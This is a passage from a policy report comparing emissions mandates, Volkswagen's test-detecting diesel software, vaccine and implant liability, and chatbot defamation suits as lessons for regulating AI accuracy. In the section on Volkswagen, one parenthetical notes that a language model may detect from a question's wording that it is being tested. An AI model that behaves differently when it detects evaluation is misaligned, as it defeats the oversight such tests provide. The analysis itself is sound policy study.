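| Nothing | $0 | $90m | $90m |
| Research only | $40m | $36m | $76m |
| Lobbying only | $5m | $50m | $55m |
| Both | $45m | $20m | $65m |

The company would do the research if it could not lobby, but because it can, it only lobbies. At a 50% chance of enforcement, the research costs $40m and saves an expected $30m. The research is worth paying for only if the company thinks enforcement is more than two-thirds likely.

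A fine of $200m would make it worth doing both, because the total would be $85m, compared with $105m for lobbying alone. But this assumes that the heavier fine doesn't change the odds of enforcement, which is doubtful given Leventhal's view of the 1970 limits. The example also omits another reason to avoid research. A company with a working electric car would find it hard to convince the regulator that nobody can build one.

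Geels, Smith Stegen and colleagues point out in *The temporal evolution of resistance strategies during low-carbon transitions* that each year of postponement saves a carmaker money. They find that American carmakers strongly resisted electric cars from the early 1990s. Japanese carmakers hardly resisted at first because they were turning to hybrids, but they began to resist when battery cars later threatened those hybrids.

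Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert (2015), in *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation*, compared carmakers' patents and sales with their political activity from 1990 to 2013. They found that companies combined innovation with political influence, and that their strategies became more constructive over time.

There is some evidence that the retreats discouraged research. Vergis and Mehta cite a count in which patents on battery cars tapered off in the late 1990s, while patents on hybrids and fuel cells (which make electricity from hydrogen) kept rising. The decline is consistent with carmakers losing interest after 1996, but disappointing batteries could also have caused it. Vergis and Mehta also report that some companies invested too much because they expected the standard to last, the kind of harm Leventhal had feared for Ford. The same could happen with an accuracy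 threshold for chatbots if every provider reported that it could not comply and the regulator could not check.

Tradable credits offer a partial remedy. The 1990 rule already let a company that sold more electric cars than required sell its surplus credits to competitors. This became important once Tesla, which sells only battery cars, entered the market. Tesla earned more than $500m from credits in the years after 2009, with Fiat Chrysler a major buyer, according to Capital & Main. A company in Tesla's position profits when its rivals fall short, so it has a reason to lobby to keep the target. Tesla's cars also showed regulators what was possible, as ITIF notes, much as Honda's engine had in Japan.

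### Recovery and repeal

CARB tightened the mandate again in 2012 and 2022. Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) explains that the 2022 version required zero-emission cars to make up 35% of sales in 2026 and 100% in 2035. Their share was 29.1% in the third quarter of 2025, so the 2026 target seemed within reach, but that share was somewhat inflated because buyers were hurrying to use a federal tax credit that ended that September.

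By then Congress had cancelled the rule. In February 2025 the EPA took three of the waivers that let California set its own limits and reclassified them as "rules", which allowed Congress to strike them down by a simple majority under the Congressional Review Act. President Trump signed the three resolutions on 12 June. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attempts To Catch a "Waive"* (2025) reports that California and ten other states sued, and that the governor issued an order the same day reaffirming the state's goals.

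The EPA tried the same method again in June 2026 with four more waivers, the oldest from 2009, and added two more in July. On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell blocked the EPA's attempt on the first four while the case continues, calling it "gamesmanship" (Inside Climate News, *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*). Her order does not revive the 2035 rule. A different judge has heard arguments over the 2025 repeal but had not ruled when California Insider published *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*. If the administration wins, California will indefinitely lose its power to regulate car exhaust, according to Shepardson's *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress* (2026).

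This makes any future target less credible. One of ITIF's conditions for innovation is that no higher authority is likely to force the regulator to relax. In 2018 ITIF used California as its example of this condition, because federal law gave the state special standing and both parties there supported environmental rules. In 2025 the federal government gave carmakers the relief from the mandate that they had sought from CARB for much of the 1990s.

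### How much the mandate achieved

ITIF calls the original mandate a good example of overreach. Citing work by Daniel Sperling, it says the rule led to "a decade of lobbying and litigation" but little new vehicle development. But Sperling himself argues in Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026) that the mandate forced carmakers to build early electric prototypes and pushed governments to invest in battery research. He joined CARB's board in 2007, so he is not neutral, but government spending on battery research did rise.

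In January 1991, four months after CARB adopted the rule, GM, Ford and Chrysler agreed to pool their battery research. The federal government put in $130m, and the carmakers and several electricity companies matched it. Yearly funding for government programmes on electric and hybrid cars rose from $18m in 1990 to $100m in 2000. *Study of the Secondary Benefits of the ZEV Mandate* (Burke, Kurani and Kenney, 2000) reports that patents related to electric cars had been falling slightly before 1991 but grew by an average of 20 a year from 1992 to 1998. Battery developers told the 1995 panel that the mandate had been crucial for attracting investors.

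It is harder to show that this research led to the electric cars people buy today. Those cars mostly use lithium-ion batteries, which Sony first sold for camcorders in 1991, and sales of laptops and phones then funded years of improvement. Tesla's first car ran on thousands of laptop-style cells. Federal, state and private investment in electric drive had also passed $10bn by 2009, and federal loans included $1.6bn for Nissan. CARB has not separated these effects well either. Legal Planet's *How Much Credit Can California Take for the Electric Vehicle Revolution?* (2023) recounts that the state auditor criticised CARB in 2021 for doing too little to measure what its individual transport programmes achieve.

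Hybrids have similarly mixed origins. Vergis and Mehta cite research suggesting that the mandate revived work on electric cars in Japan, but that government support, Toyota's leadership and concern about energy kept the Prius going. By 2017 Toyota had built nearly four million Priuses. A former GM emissions chief thought that encouraging hybrids was the logical next step, and that CARB had skipped it by insisting on zero emissions.

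The mandate looks like a failure as a deadline but a moderate success at starting research early. The amendments probably slowed that research, but without them the rule might not have lasted long enough for Tesla to sell credits under it.

Much of the cleaner air came from petrol cars. Carmakers had put more than a million partial-credit cars on the market by 2010. *Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program* (Bedsworth and Taylor, 2007) concludes that the programme improved air quality by very different means from those its creators intended. *Driving Emissions to Zero* (Dixon, Porche and Kulick, 2002) had recommended tighter emission limits for light vehicles in general, with a focus on performance standards. Under the original mandate, a petrol car that emitted almost nothing did not count towards the 10% requirement. A law that required chatbots to make no false statements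 would have the same flaw, because a provider that cut its error rate from 10% to 1% would still break it.

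## Volkswagen's diesel engines: passing the test without meeting the limit

Volkswagen secretly evaded an American limit on diesel exhaust, whereas carmakers fought California's electric car mandate mostly in the open. The company fitted its diesel cars with software that cleaned the exhaust properly only during official tests. It sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States from 2009 to 2015, and some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road.

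### A limit that made diesels harder to sell

In 1999 the EPA adopted limits on nitrogen oxides more than 90% below the previous ones. Once they applied in full, a carmaker's new cars could emit at most 0.07 grams per mile (0.043 per kilometre) on average, about a sixth of what Congress had first demanded in 1970. Earlier rules had let diesels emit more than petrol cars, and European rules still did, but the new American limit was the same for both. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that some people doubted diesels could meet the limit, while the EPA and some carmakers expected new equipment to solve the problem. The limit was therefore close to a technology-forcing rule for diesels.

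A diesel engine injects fuel into hot compressed air, where the two mix unevenly and some of the fuel turns to soot. Burning the fuel hotter and with more oxygen leaves less soot but produces more nitrogen oxides. Tuning the engine to use less fuel also produces more nitrogen oxides. Engineers can treat the exhaust instead, but *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that every treatment has a drawback.

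| Treatment | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust recirculation | Sends some exhaust back into the engine, so less nitrogen oxide forms | More soot |
| Storage catalyst | Traps nitrogen oxides for up to five minutes, then needs a burst of extra fuel to clear it | Higher fuel use and more soot |
| Urea injection | Adds a urea solution that helps break down nitrogen oxides | A more complex system, with a tank that someone has to refill |
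| Particle filter | Traps soot and burns it off about every 500 km | Extra load on the engine, and the filter wears out |

The first two treatments reduce nitrogen oxides but put more soot into the filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the law required 120,000.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and accepted as true the statement of facts in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. According to the statement, its engineers were designing a 2-litre diesel for the American market in 2006 when their supervisors realised they could not make an engine that would both meet the emissions limit and attract enough buyers. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had a similar problem with a 3-litre engine that used urea. Injecting enough urea would have required either a bigger tank, which would have reduced boot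 space, or more frequent visits to the garage. Audi's software saved urea by injecting less of it on the road than in tests.

### How the cars recognised a test

In an official test, a technician drives the car through a fixed sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The main American sequence lasts 31 minutes and covers 11 miles at an average of 21 miles an hour. The sequence is public, so an independent laboratory can repeat the test.

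Volkswagen's software checked whether the car was following one of these sequences, using clues such as the time and distance travelled. If it was, the exhaust treatment worked at full strength. Otherwise the car switched to a second mode with much weaker treatment.

Some engineers objected. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues that the Audi-based software was pure "cycle-beating" and that they could not use it in that form in America. In November a senior supervisor heard the objections, decided to go ahead anyway and told the people in the room, in effect, not to get caught.

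In 2012 parts began to fail on some of the cars. Engineers suspected that the software was mistaking ordinary driving for a test and keeping the cars in the clean mode for longer than the exhaust system could withstand. They made the software better at detecting tests. The cars now started in the dirtier mode and switched to the clean one only when the software detected a test. One new sign it used was that the steering wheel stayed still, as it does on a dynamometer. Volkswagen also installed the change in cars it had already sold, telling owners and regulators that the update was an improvement.

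### The $69,000 study

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, knew that European diesels often emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory. It paid West Virginia University $69,387 to test three diesels sold under the stricter American limit, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The researchers rented two cars, obtained the third from a private owner and drove them around California with a portable exhaust analyser. California's regulator, CARB, also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results without naming the manufacturers. The two cars with the highest emissions were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed,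 and the third was a BMW.

| Nitrogen oxides in grams per km (limit 0.043) | Volkswagen with storage catalyst | Volkswagen with urea | BMW with urea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.022 | 0.016 | – |
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | – |
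| City, San Francisco | – | 0.815 | 0.053 |

The Los Angeles city route is the best comparison because it mostly follows the streets that the official test was originally based on. The two Volkswagens emitted about 45 and 50 times as much on this route as in the laboratory. The laboratory test even included a cold start, which raises emissions, while the cars were already warm when the road drives began.

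The BMW stayed fairly close to the limit except in the hills, where it emitted about ten times as much. Yacobucci concludes that Volkswagen's problem was not technical feasibility. That is probably right, but the BMW was a much heavier car with a 3-litre engine, so its results don't show that Volkswagen could have met the limit in a small car at a price buyers would accept.

The researchers did not suspect fraud. They took the low laboratory results as confirmation that the Volkswagens were working as intended, and suggested that the catalyst might be too small or that the car might be saving urea. CARB and the EPA then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year, and the company blamed driving patterns and technical faults. The regulators' one effective threat was to refuse approval for the 2016 models. In August 2015, after they made that threat, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his supervisors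 and told CARB that the cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer.

### What Volkswagen paid

Volkswagen agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8bn and civil penalties of $1.5bn. It had already settled claims over the 2-litre cars for up to $14.7bn and over the 3-litre cars for $1bn, according to the department's press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The total of about $20bn is roughly $34,000 per car. It includes $2bn that Volkswagen promised to spend over ten years on infrastructure and publicity for zero-emission cars. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees.

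Prosecutors calculated the criminal fine by multiplying a loss of $8.5bn, much like the multiplied damages in the earlier chatbot example. Under sentencing guidelines, the fine for a company as culpable as Volkswagen is two to four times the loss, so the lowest fine in the range was $17.1bn. They took off about 20% for cooperation, then subtracted $11bn for what Volkswagen had already agreed to pay car owners and an environmental trust.

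This was more lenient than it looks. The $8.5bn was half of the estimated loss, because both sides had agreed to discount the estimate for the risk of losing in court. The fine and the $11bn total $13.8bn, less than the full estimate of about $17bn, so they include nothing extra to make up for frauds that go undetected.

### The wider gap in Europe

Volkswagen reportedly put the software in 11 million cars worldwide, but other makers' diesels also had high emissions on the road. Thompson and colleagues cite research by European Commission scientists that found diesels built to several generations of European limits emitted on average four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 new diesels, covering 6,400 km, and put average emissions at about seven times the latest European limit.

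A carmaker could produce such a gap without software that recognised a test. The European laboratory test lasted less than 20 minutes and required very gentle driving. On a common measure of how hard a car accelerates, Thompson and colleagues' routes in California scored about 1.6 to 2.2 times as high as the European test. A company could therefore design its exhaust treatment to cope with gentle acceleration and let emissions rise when the driver accelerated harder. The EU also had no equivalent of the American programme for testing cars after sale.

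European law forbade software that weakened the exhaust treatment in normal use, but it made an exception for protecting the engine. Many carmakers used this exception to weaken the treatment in cool weather, while the official test took place in a warm laboratory. In July 2022 the EU's highest court ruled against a Volkswagen design whose treatment worked fully only between 15 and 33°C, since much of Europe is below 15°C for much of the year. Carmakers had relied on a generous reading of the exception for years before the court rejected it, and this was a way of gaming the test even where it was legal.

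### Testing on the road

In 2014 American regulators required on-road checks for heavy vehicles but not for cars. In 1998 they had accused seven makers of heavy-duty engines of using "defeat devices", the legal term for equipment that switches off emission controls. After the Volkswagen scandal broke, the EPA told carmakers that it might add tests for such devices. Volkswagen had to test its future cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

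The EU made on-road testing part of the approval of new models from September 2017. A tester attaches a portable analyser to the car and drives it in ordinary traffic, so the speeds differ each time. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The EU reduced this to 1.43 times for new models from 2020, leaving a margin meant to cover measurement error. Portable analysers are fairly accurate. In one of Thompson and colleagues' comparisons, the portable analyser measured 0.015 grams per kilometre when the laboratory's instruments measured 0.018.

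Roadside sensors in European cities have since recorded much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from older ones. Some of those older cars had to meet the same laboratory limit, so a stricter limit cannot explain the whole improvement. The road test probably explains much of it, although the EU introduced a more demanding laboratory test at the same time and carmakers were under close scrutiny after the scandal. The road test excludes extreme cold, high altitudes and very aggressive driving, so carmakers still have less reason to control emissions in those conditions.

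### When gaming pays

A firm is likely to game a test when the test is known and fixed, the product can detect when it is being tested, officials rarely check products in ordinary use, and the firm gains more from gaming the test than it expects to lose in penalties.

Regulators often have good reasons to publish a fixed test. Firms need to know what the law requires, and other laboratories must be able to repeat the measurement, as the court insisted in the dispute over airbag dummies. The European officials who designed the road test had also considered generating random driving sequences in the laboratory, which would have let carmakers know the rules of the test but not the exact sequence.

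Detecting a test does not require modern software, and the EPA accused Volkswagen and Chrysler of using defeat devices as early as 1973. But a modern engine's computer already receives the car's speed and many other readings, so test detection is very easy to add and hard to see from outside. (A language model may likewise detect from a question's wording that it is being tested.) Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406. They also found one, based on a timer, in the Fiat 500X.

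Repeating the official test more often would not have caught Volkswagen. Each year the EPA tested only a few dozen cars that had already been sold, in its own laboratory, and carmakers did further tests themselves. Neither programme found anything wrong with the Volkswagens. The West Virginia researchers tested only three cars but found the problem because they tested them under different conditions.

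The expected penalty for cheating depends on the chance of being caught and the amount paid if caught. In 1998 Honda paid $267m to settle accusations that it had used defeat devices. Suppose that in 2006 Volkswagen expected to pay the same if caught, and thought the chance of this was one in four (an invented figure). Its expected penalty would have been about $67m, or $113 for each of the 590,000 cars. Cheating would have looked profitable if meeting the limit cost more than that per car, including lost sales. At the same odds, the $20bn that Volkswagen eventually agreed to pay would have made the expected penalty about $8,500 per car, but nobody had paid anything close to $20bn when its engineers decided to cheat.

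## Vaccines and medical implants: when liability drove suppliers out

American vaccine makers in the 1980s, and firms that sold materials to implant makers a few years later, faced pressure from lawsuits rather than from a new technical limit. Their possible legal costs were many times what they earned from the products. Many stopped selling, and Congress limited their liability to keep the products available. Where liability has been more moderate, researchers have often found that it goes with more innovation.

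### The whooping-cough suits

The DTP vaccine protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The American version dated from the 1940s and contained whole, inactivated pertussis bacteria. It greatly reduced deaths from whooping cough, but it often caused pain and fever, and in rare cases a seizure. In 1982 an NBC documentary, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, alleged that it left children with permanent brain damage. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, nobody had demonstrated any long-term effects.

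Families brought nine suits against makers of the DTP vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes a calculation that plaintiffs claimed $1.3bn in 1984, more than 20 times the year's sales of the vaccine, or over $56 for every $2.80 dose sold. Plaintiffs usually claim more than they win, but companies have to plan for the chance of losing, and vaccine makers were having trouble getting insurance.

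Two of the three American makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and the country ran short of vaccine when Lederle had production problems in 1984. Counts of the remaining makers differ slightly. NDSU's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025) counts one by the end of 1985. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) counts two in 1986, along with one maker each of the polio vaccine and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

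Lederle's price reached $11.40 a dose in 1986, about four times the market price two years earlier. Economists don't necessarily object when liability raises a price, because buyers then take the product's risks into account. But many of these liability claims were for injuries the vaccine may not have caused. Vaccination also protects other people's children, so when a family goes without, society loses more than the family does.

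### A fund that pays without proof of fault

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 requires families to take most claims to a special fund first. They file a petition against the federal government, and an official called a special master normally decides it within 240 days. A table lists the recognised side effects of each vaccine and how soon after the injection they should appear. If a child's injury is in the table and appeared in time, the family wins unless the government proves that the vaccine did not cause it. For any other injury, the family has to prove that the vaccine was the cause. The fund pays for care, lost earnings and suffering, and it pays $250,000 for a death. It also covers legal fees, even for reasonable claims that fail.

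A tax on each dose finances the fund. From 1988 to 1992 the tax was $4.56 for DTP but only 6 cents for a childhood vaccine against diphtheria and tetanus alone, so nearly all of the DTP tax was for the whooping-cough component. A tax set this way resembles strict liability, since a vaccine that leads to more claims costs more. But a maker that improves its vaccine gains nothing until Congress lowers the rate. After 1997 the tax was 75 cents a dose for each disease, which removed most of the difference in tax between risky and safe vaccines.

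Lederle later cut its list price to $5.41. With the tax, this came to $9.97, about 13% less than in 1986, and a company executive credited the fund and the decline in lawsuits, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported.

Kim and colleagues tested the Act's effect on the whole industry by comparing four vaccines it covered with vaccines it did not, using data from 1980 to 1995. Production of the covered vaccines rose relative to the others. The number of clinical trials, their measure of development, generally did not, except where one company had a monopoly. They also studied vaccines that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began to pay for in 1984 and 1993. Medicare's payments increased production three to six times as much as the Act had, and they also increased development.

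### Did the suits bring a safer vaccine?

An acellular pertussis vaccine contains a few purified parts of the bacterium instead of the whole cell, and it causes fewer and milder reactions. It eventually replaced the whole-cell vaccine in the United States, so the lawsuits might seem to show that liability can force technology to improve.

The dates don't support this very well. Japanese researchers began work on acellular vaccines after their country stopped using DTP in the mid-1970s, and Japan has used only acellular ones since 1981, according to *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)*. The wave of American lawsuits had barely started by then. American regulators approved Lederle's acellular vaccine for the fourth and fifth doses in December 1991 and for the first three in December 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption* (2011).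 The old vaccine stayed on sale until 1998.

The suits may still have given American companies a reason to adopt the Japanese idea, since a maker facing claims of 200 times its sales would want a vaccine that causes fewer reactions. But if the suits had been driving the research, development would probably have fallen once Congress removed most of the threat, and Kim and colleagues found no general change. With only four covered vaccines, their study could easily have missed a small effect. The suits probably had little to do with the invention of the acellular vaccine and had at most a modest effect on how soon Americans got it.

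Hannah Bruesewitz's family argued that liability should have done more. Hannah began having seizures within a day of receiving the old vaccine in April 1992, before regulators had approved the acellular version for the dose she needed. The family's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court (2010) that scientists had discovered a safer design about 30 years earlier. The Court held, six to two, that the 1986 Act bars every claim that a company should have designed its vaccine differently. Families can still sue over a badly made batch or, in some cases, a missing warning.

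Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, objected to the alternative, which would make a company liable if a safer design was feasible without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. He asked how much more a safer vaccine could cost, or how much less protection it could give, before a judge should call it compromised. This was a real difficulty. *Evaluating the Relationship Between the Introduction of the Acellular Pertussis Vaccine* later examined whether the acellular vaccine contributed to the return of whooping cough. A court judging a chatbot's design would similarly have to decide how many correct answers a provider may give up to avoid one false one.

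### Five cents' worth of plastic

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American producer of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons liked the product at first, but some years later they found that the implants were breaking into fragments and that patients were losing bone. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and its patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the polymer for the implants.

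Each jaw implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. The company won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40m. DuPont spent that money proving it was not liable, so neither negligence nor strict liability explains the expense. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants.

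DuPont stopped selling materials for all permanent implants, and several other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. They gave up little revenue, since implants brought in only 0.005% as much as their other markets.

Galasso and Luo (2019) explain the withdrawal with a simple model in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*. A supplier sells a material both to implant makers and to much larger industries. To use invented dollar amounts, suppose the most that implant makers would pay for a unit varies evenly from nothing to $100, and an extra unit costs nothing to produce. The supplier chooses the price that earns it the most.

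| Expected legal cost per unit | Best price | Implant makers that buy | Profit per 100 implant makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | 50% | $2,500 |
| $40 | $70 | 30% | $900 |
| $80 | $90 | 10% | $100 |
| $100 or more | none | none | $0 |

Moderate liability makes the supplier raise its price and lose some customers. Once the legal cost reaches $100, the supplier can't cover it at any price and leaves the market. Its own research changes little, because most of its income comes from elsewhere. The implant makers suffer most, even though nobody in the model has sued them.

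### The effect on implant patents

To test this, Galasso and Luo used 46,645 American medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995, which the patent office sorts into about 2,700 narrow subclasses. They compared subclasses in which at least 80% of the patents concerned implants with all the others. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the products themselves had failed, to measure the effect on other implants, such as heart valves and artificial hips.

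Before 1990, implant subclasses averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than non-implant subclasses, and the two groups followed similar trends. From 1990 on, non-implant subclasses averaged 2.06 patents a year. If the gap had stayed the same, implant subclasses would have averaged 1.54, but they fell short of this by about 0.56, or 36%. The shortfall grew steadily as more suppliers withdrew, and by 1995 it was about four times as large as in 1990.

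The fall in implant patenting seems to have come from the loss of suppliers rather than from patients' fear of implants or implant makers' fear of being sued themselves. Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones, which sold in the same American market but could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. Implant patenting by American companies fell significantly relative to patenting by the foreign companies. Hospital data also showed no clear drop in implant operations. Some companies may have moved researchers from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the difference in patenting between the two, but Galasso and Luo estimate that this explains at most 17% of the effect.

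Applications to sell high-risk implants also fell, by about half, although this estimate is less precise. The number of patents on the polymers themselves did not fall, even at DuPont.

Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998 to protect suppliers that only provide materials. Four or five years later, implant patenting was back to its earlier level relative to other devices. The evidence for the Act's effect is weaker than the evidence for the original decline, because implant makers had also been finding new suppliers and offering to cover suppliers' legal costs. Patenting did not rise above its earlier level to make up for the lost years, so companies had apparently abandoned inventions, not just postponed them. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1bn a year or more, but that estimate does not fully count the injuries avoided because bad devices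 never reached the market.

They suggest that AI could have the same problem, because many small AI companies depend on a few large suppliers. A provider might, for example, refuse to supply its model to operators that give medical or legal advice. But a law like the one from 1998 would fit language models badly. It protects a supplier only if the supplier takes no part in designing the implant and the material is sound. When a chatbot states a falsehood, the fault is usually in the model, which the operator cannot retrain. Exempting the provider would keep the model on the market but remove the legal pressure on the one company that could improve it.

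### Where liability went with more innovation

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that among American manufacturers, low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. They estimated that liability at the sample's average level raised research spending relative to company size by 15%. The link was stronger for product research than for research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to design safer products.

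The study covers large companies from 1980 to 1984 and uses the cost of liability insurance to measure the threat of lawsuits. It compares different companies over a short period, so it cannot easily establish what caused what. For example, a company that launches many untested products may both do more research and pay more for insurance. Research spending is also not the same as safety. The general pattern, in which liability helps up to a point and then hurts, is plausible and fits the other evidence, but the 15% figure and the level at which the effect turned negative are not reliable guides to what AI companies would do.

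The vaccine makers and DuPont were far beyond any such turning point, and so were American makers of small aircraft. Viscusi writes that victims or their families sued the manufacturers after 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85% of accidents, and that the industry had nearly stopped production by the 1990s.

Suits against the company that made the faulty product seem to do less damage than suits against its suppliers. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced mass litigation over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. The litigation lasted about seven years on average. The decline did not spread to other types of device, it ended soon after the litigation did, and the companies did not slow their patenting. Devices they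 introduced during and after the suits were also less likely than earlier ones to be associated with deaths and injuries.

One reason for the temporary decline is that a redesign can be used as evidence that the original product was defective, so lawyers advise caution about changing a product during a lawsuit. States have different rules on such evidence. A seven-year delay would be perverse for a chatbot, because a provider can often correct a model within weeks and waiting would expose far more people to the error.

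Holding the users of a technology liable can also create demand for a better one. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. According to a Cato Institute brief, doctors in fields with many malpractice claims may adopt a new device mainly to protect themselves, so they have less use for it when the risk of a suit falls. Similarly, an operator that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes would have a reason to pay more for an accurate model. This would affect the provider's sales without anyone having to sue it.

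### What courts expect of an industry

Under negligence, much depends on how a court treats a company that does what all its competitors do. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932 by Learned Hand, the judge whose formula for reasonable care appeared earlier. Some tugboats had no radio receivers, missed the weather reports and met a storm. Carrying a radio was not yet the custom among tug owners, but Hand held these owners negligent anyway, writing that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

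The word "available" is the important one for technology-forcing. Hand could blame the owners for not having a radio because other tugs already carried one, and he did not ask them to invent it. Liability can spread an existing technology quickly when leaving it out looks careless. For example, American courts began to admit X-ray images as evidence in 1897, and surgeons soon heard that they should take X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves.

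A manufacturer can also argue that its product matched the state of the art, meaning that nobody at the time knew of the danger or had a workable way to avoid it. This is a stronger argument than pointing to industry custom, because it concerns what was possible rather than what was usual. Courts differ on when they accept it, but in many design cases the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative existed. The pressure therefore falls mainly on companies that lag behind, as it would under the "negligent falsehoods" standard that Evans and colleagues proposed. If one provider halves its model's error rate at little cost, a plaintiff can use that model as evidence against a competitor that did not.

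Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, reviewed 107 American cases and found that courts almost never treated compliance with an official or industry standard as conclusive. Violating a standard was also seldom enough by itself to make a company liable. In most cases the standard was one piece of evidence among others. The sample came from keyword searches and is not comprehensive, and Hurwitz used ChatGPT to look for patterns and write the first draft of the survey before revising it. The survey is therefore better evidence of the kinds of argument that courts hear than of how often each one succeeds.

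Courts differ on how a standard may be used. One court let a plaintiff cite a safety standard published after the manufacturer had built the machine, to show that a more stable design had been feasible. Another refused to accept a 1975 standard as proof of what the industry knew in 1974. In strict liability cases, Pennsylvania does not let a manufacturer defend a product's design by showing that it met industry or government standards, because its courts think such evidence shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct.

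Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be especially cautious with standards for AI. Committees are writing these standards before there is much of the accident experience that long-established customs reflect. Tesla won permission to cite an engineering standard in a trial over a crash involving its Autopilot system, but the jury still ordered it to pay more than $240m.

A legislature can make compliance with regulation a stronger defense against liability. Michigan had a law that protected makers of federally approved drugs from liability, with some exceptions, and the 1986 vaccine Act protects vaccine makers similarly. If a government set an accuracy threshold for chatbots without such protection, a provider could meet it and still lose a suit over one of the false answers the threshold allows. With such protection, a provider that met the threshold would have little legal reason to reduce its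 error rate further.

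## Court cases over false AI statements in the United States and Germany

People who sue over a chatbot's false statements in the United States usually claim defamation, which means harming someone's reputation with a falsehood. No American court appears to have awarded damages in such a case yet, but judges let two suits against Google go ahead in July and September 2026. German courts have been quicker to rule against AI companies, mainly because they can order a company to stop repeating a falsehood without deciding whether anyone was careless.

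An American defamation plaintiff has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact to someone else and was at fault. For a private person, fault usually means negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", the legal term for knowing that the statement was false or recklessly ignoring whether it was. This test depends on what the speaker believed, much like the honesty standard that Evans and colleagues thought unsuitable for machines.

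### Why Walters lost against OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT produced a made-up passage saying that Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the case, had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl soon found out that this was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

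One reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the passage as fact. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes a later judge's summary of the evidence. Riehl had deliberately chosen a chatbot, and it had given him invented answers before. He had accepted terms that warned of incorrect output and seen several other warnings. ChatGPT had also replied that it could not provide what he wanted.

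Under this reasoning, a provider can reduce its liability by warning people that its model is unreliable, which takes almost no effort. Warnings may reduce the harm, because some readers will check what the model tells them, but they don't lower the error rate. Liability also grows as models improve. People have more reason to believe a chatbot that is usually right, so a court is more likely to treat its remaining errors as statements of fact.

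Walters also had to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. But according to the Delaware judge Adams (2026) in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a separate case, Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. His negligence argument failed too. OpenAI described its efforts to reduce errors, and Walters did not show what a reasonable company would have done differently. The Georgia court thought that treating the release of a fallible model as negligent in itself would amount to strict liability.

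A later plaintiff could do better by pointing to a precaution that a competitor already takes, such as checking accusations against a source before showing them. That precaution would play the same role as the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

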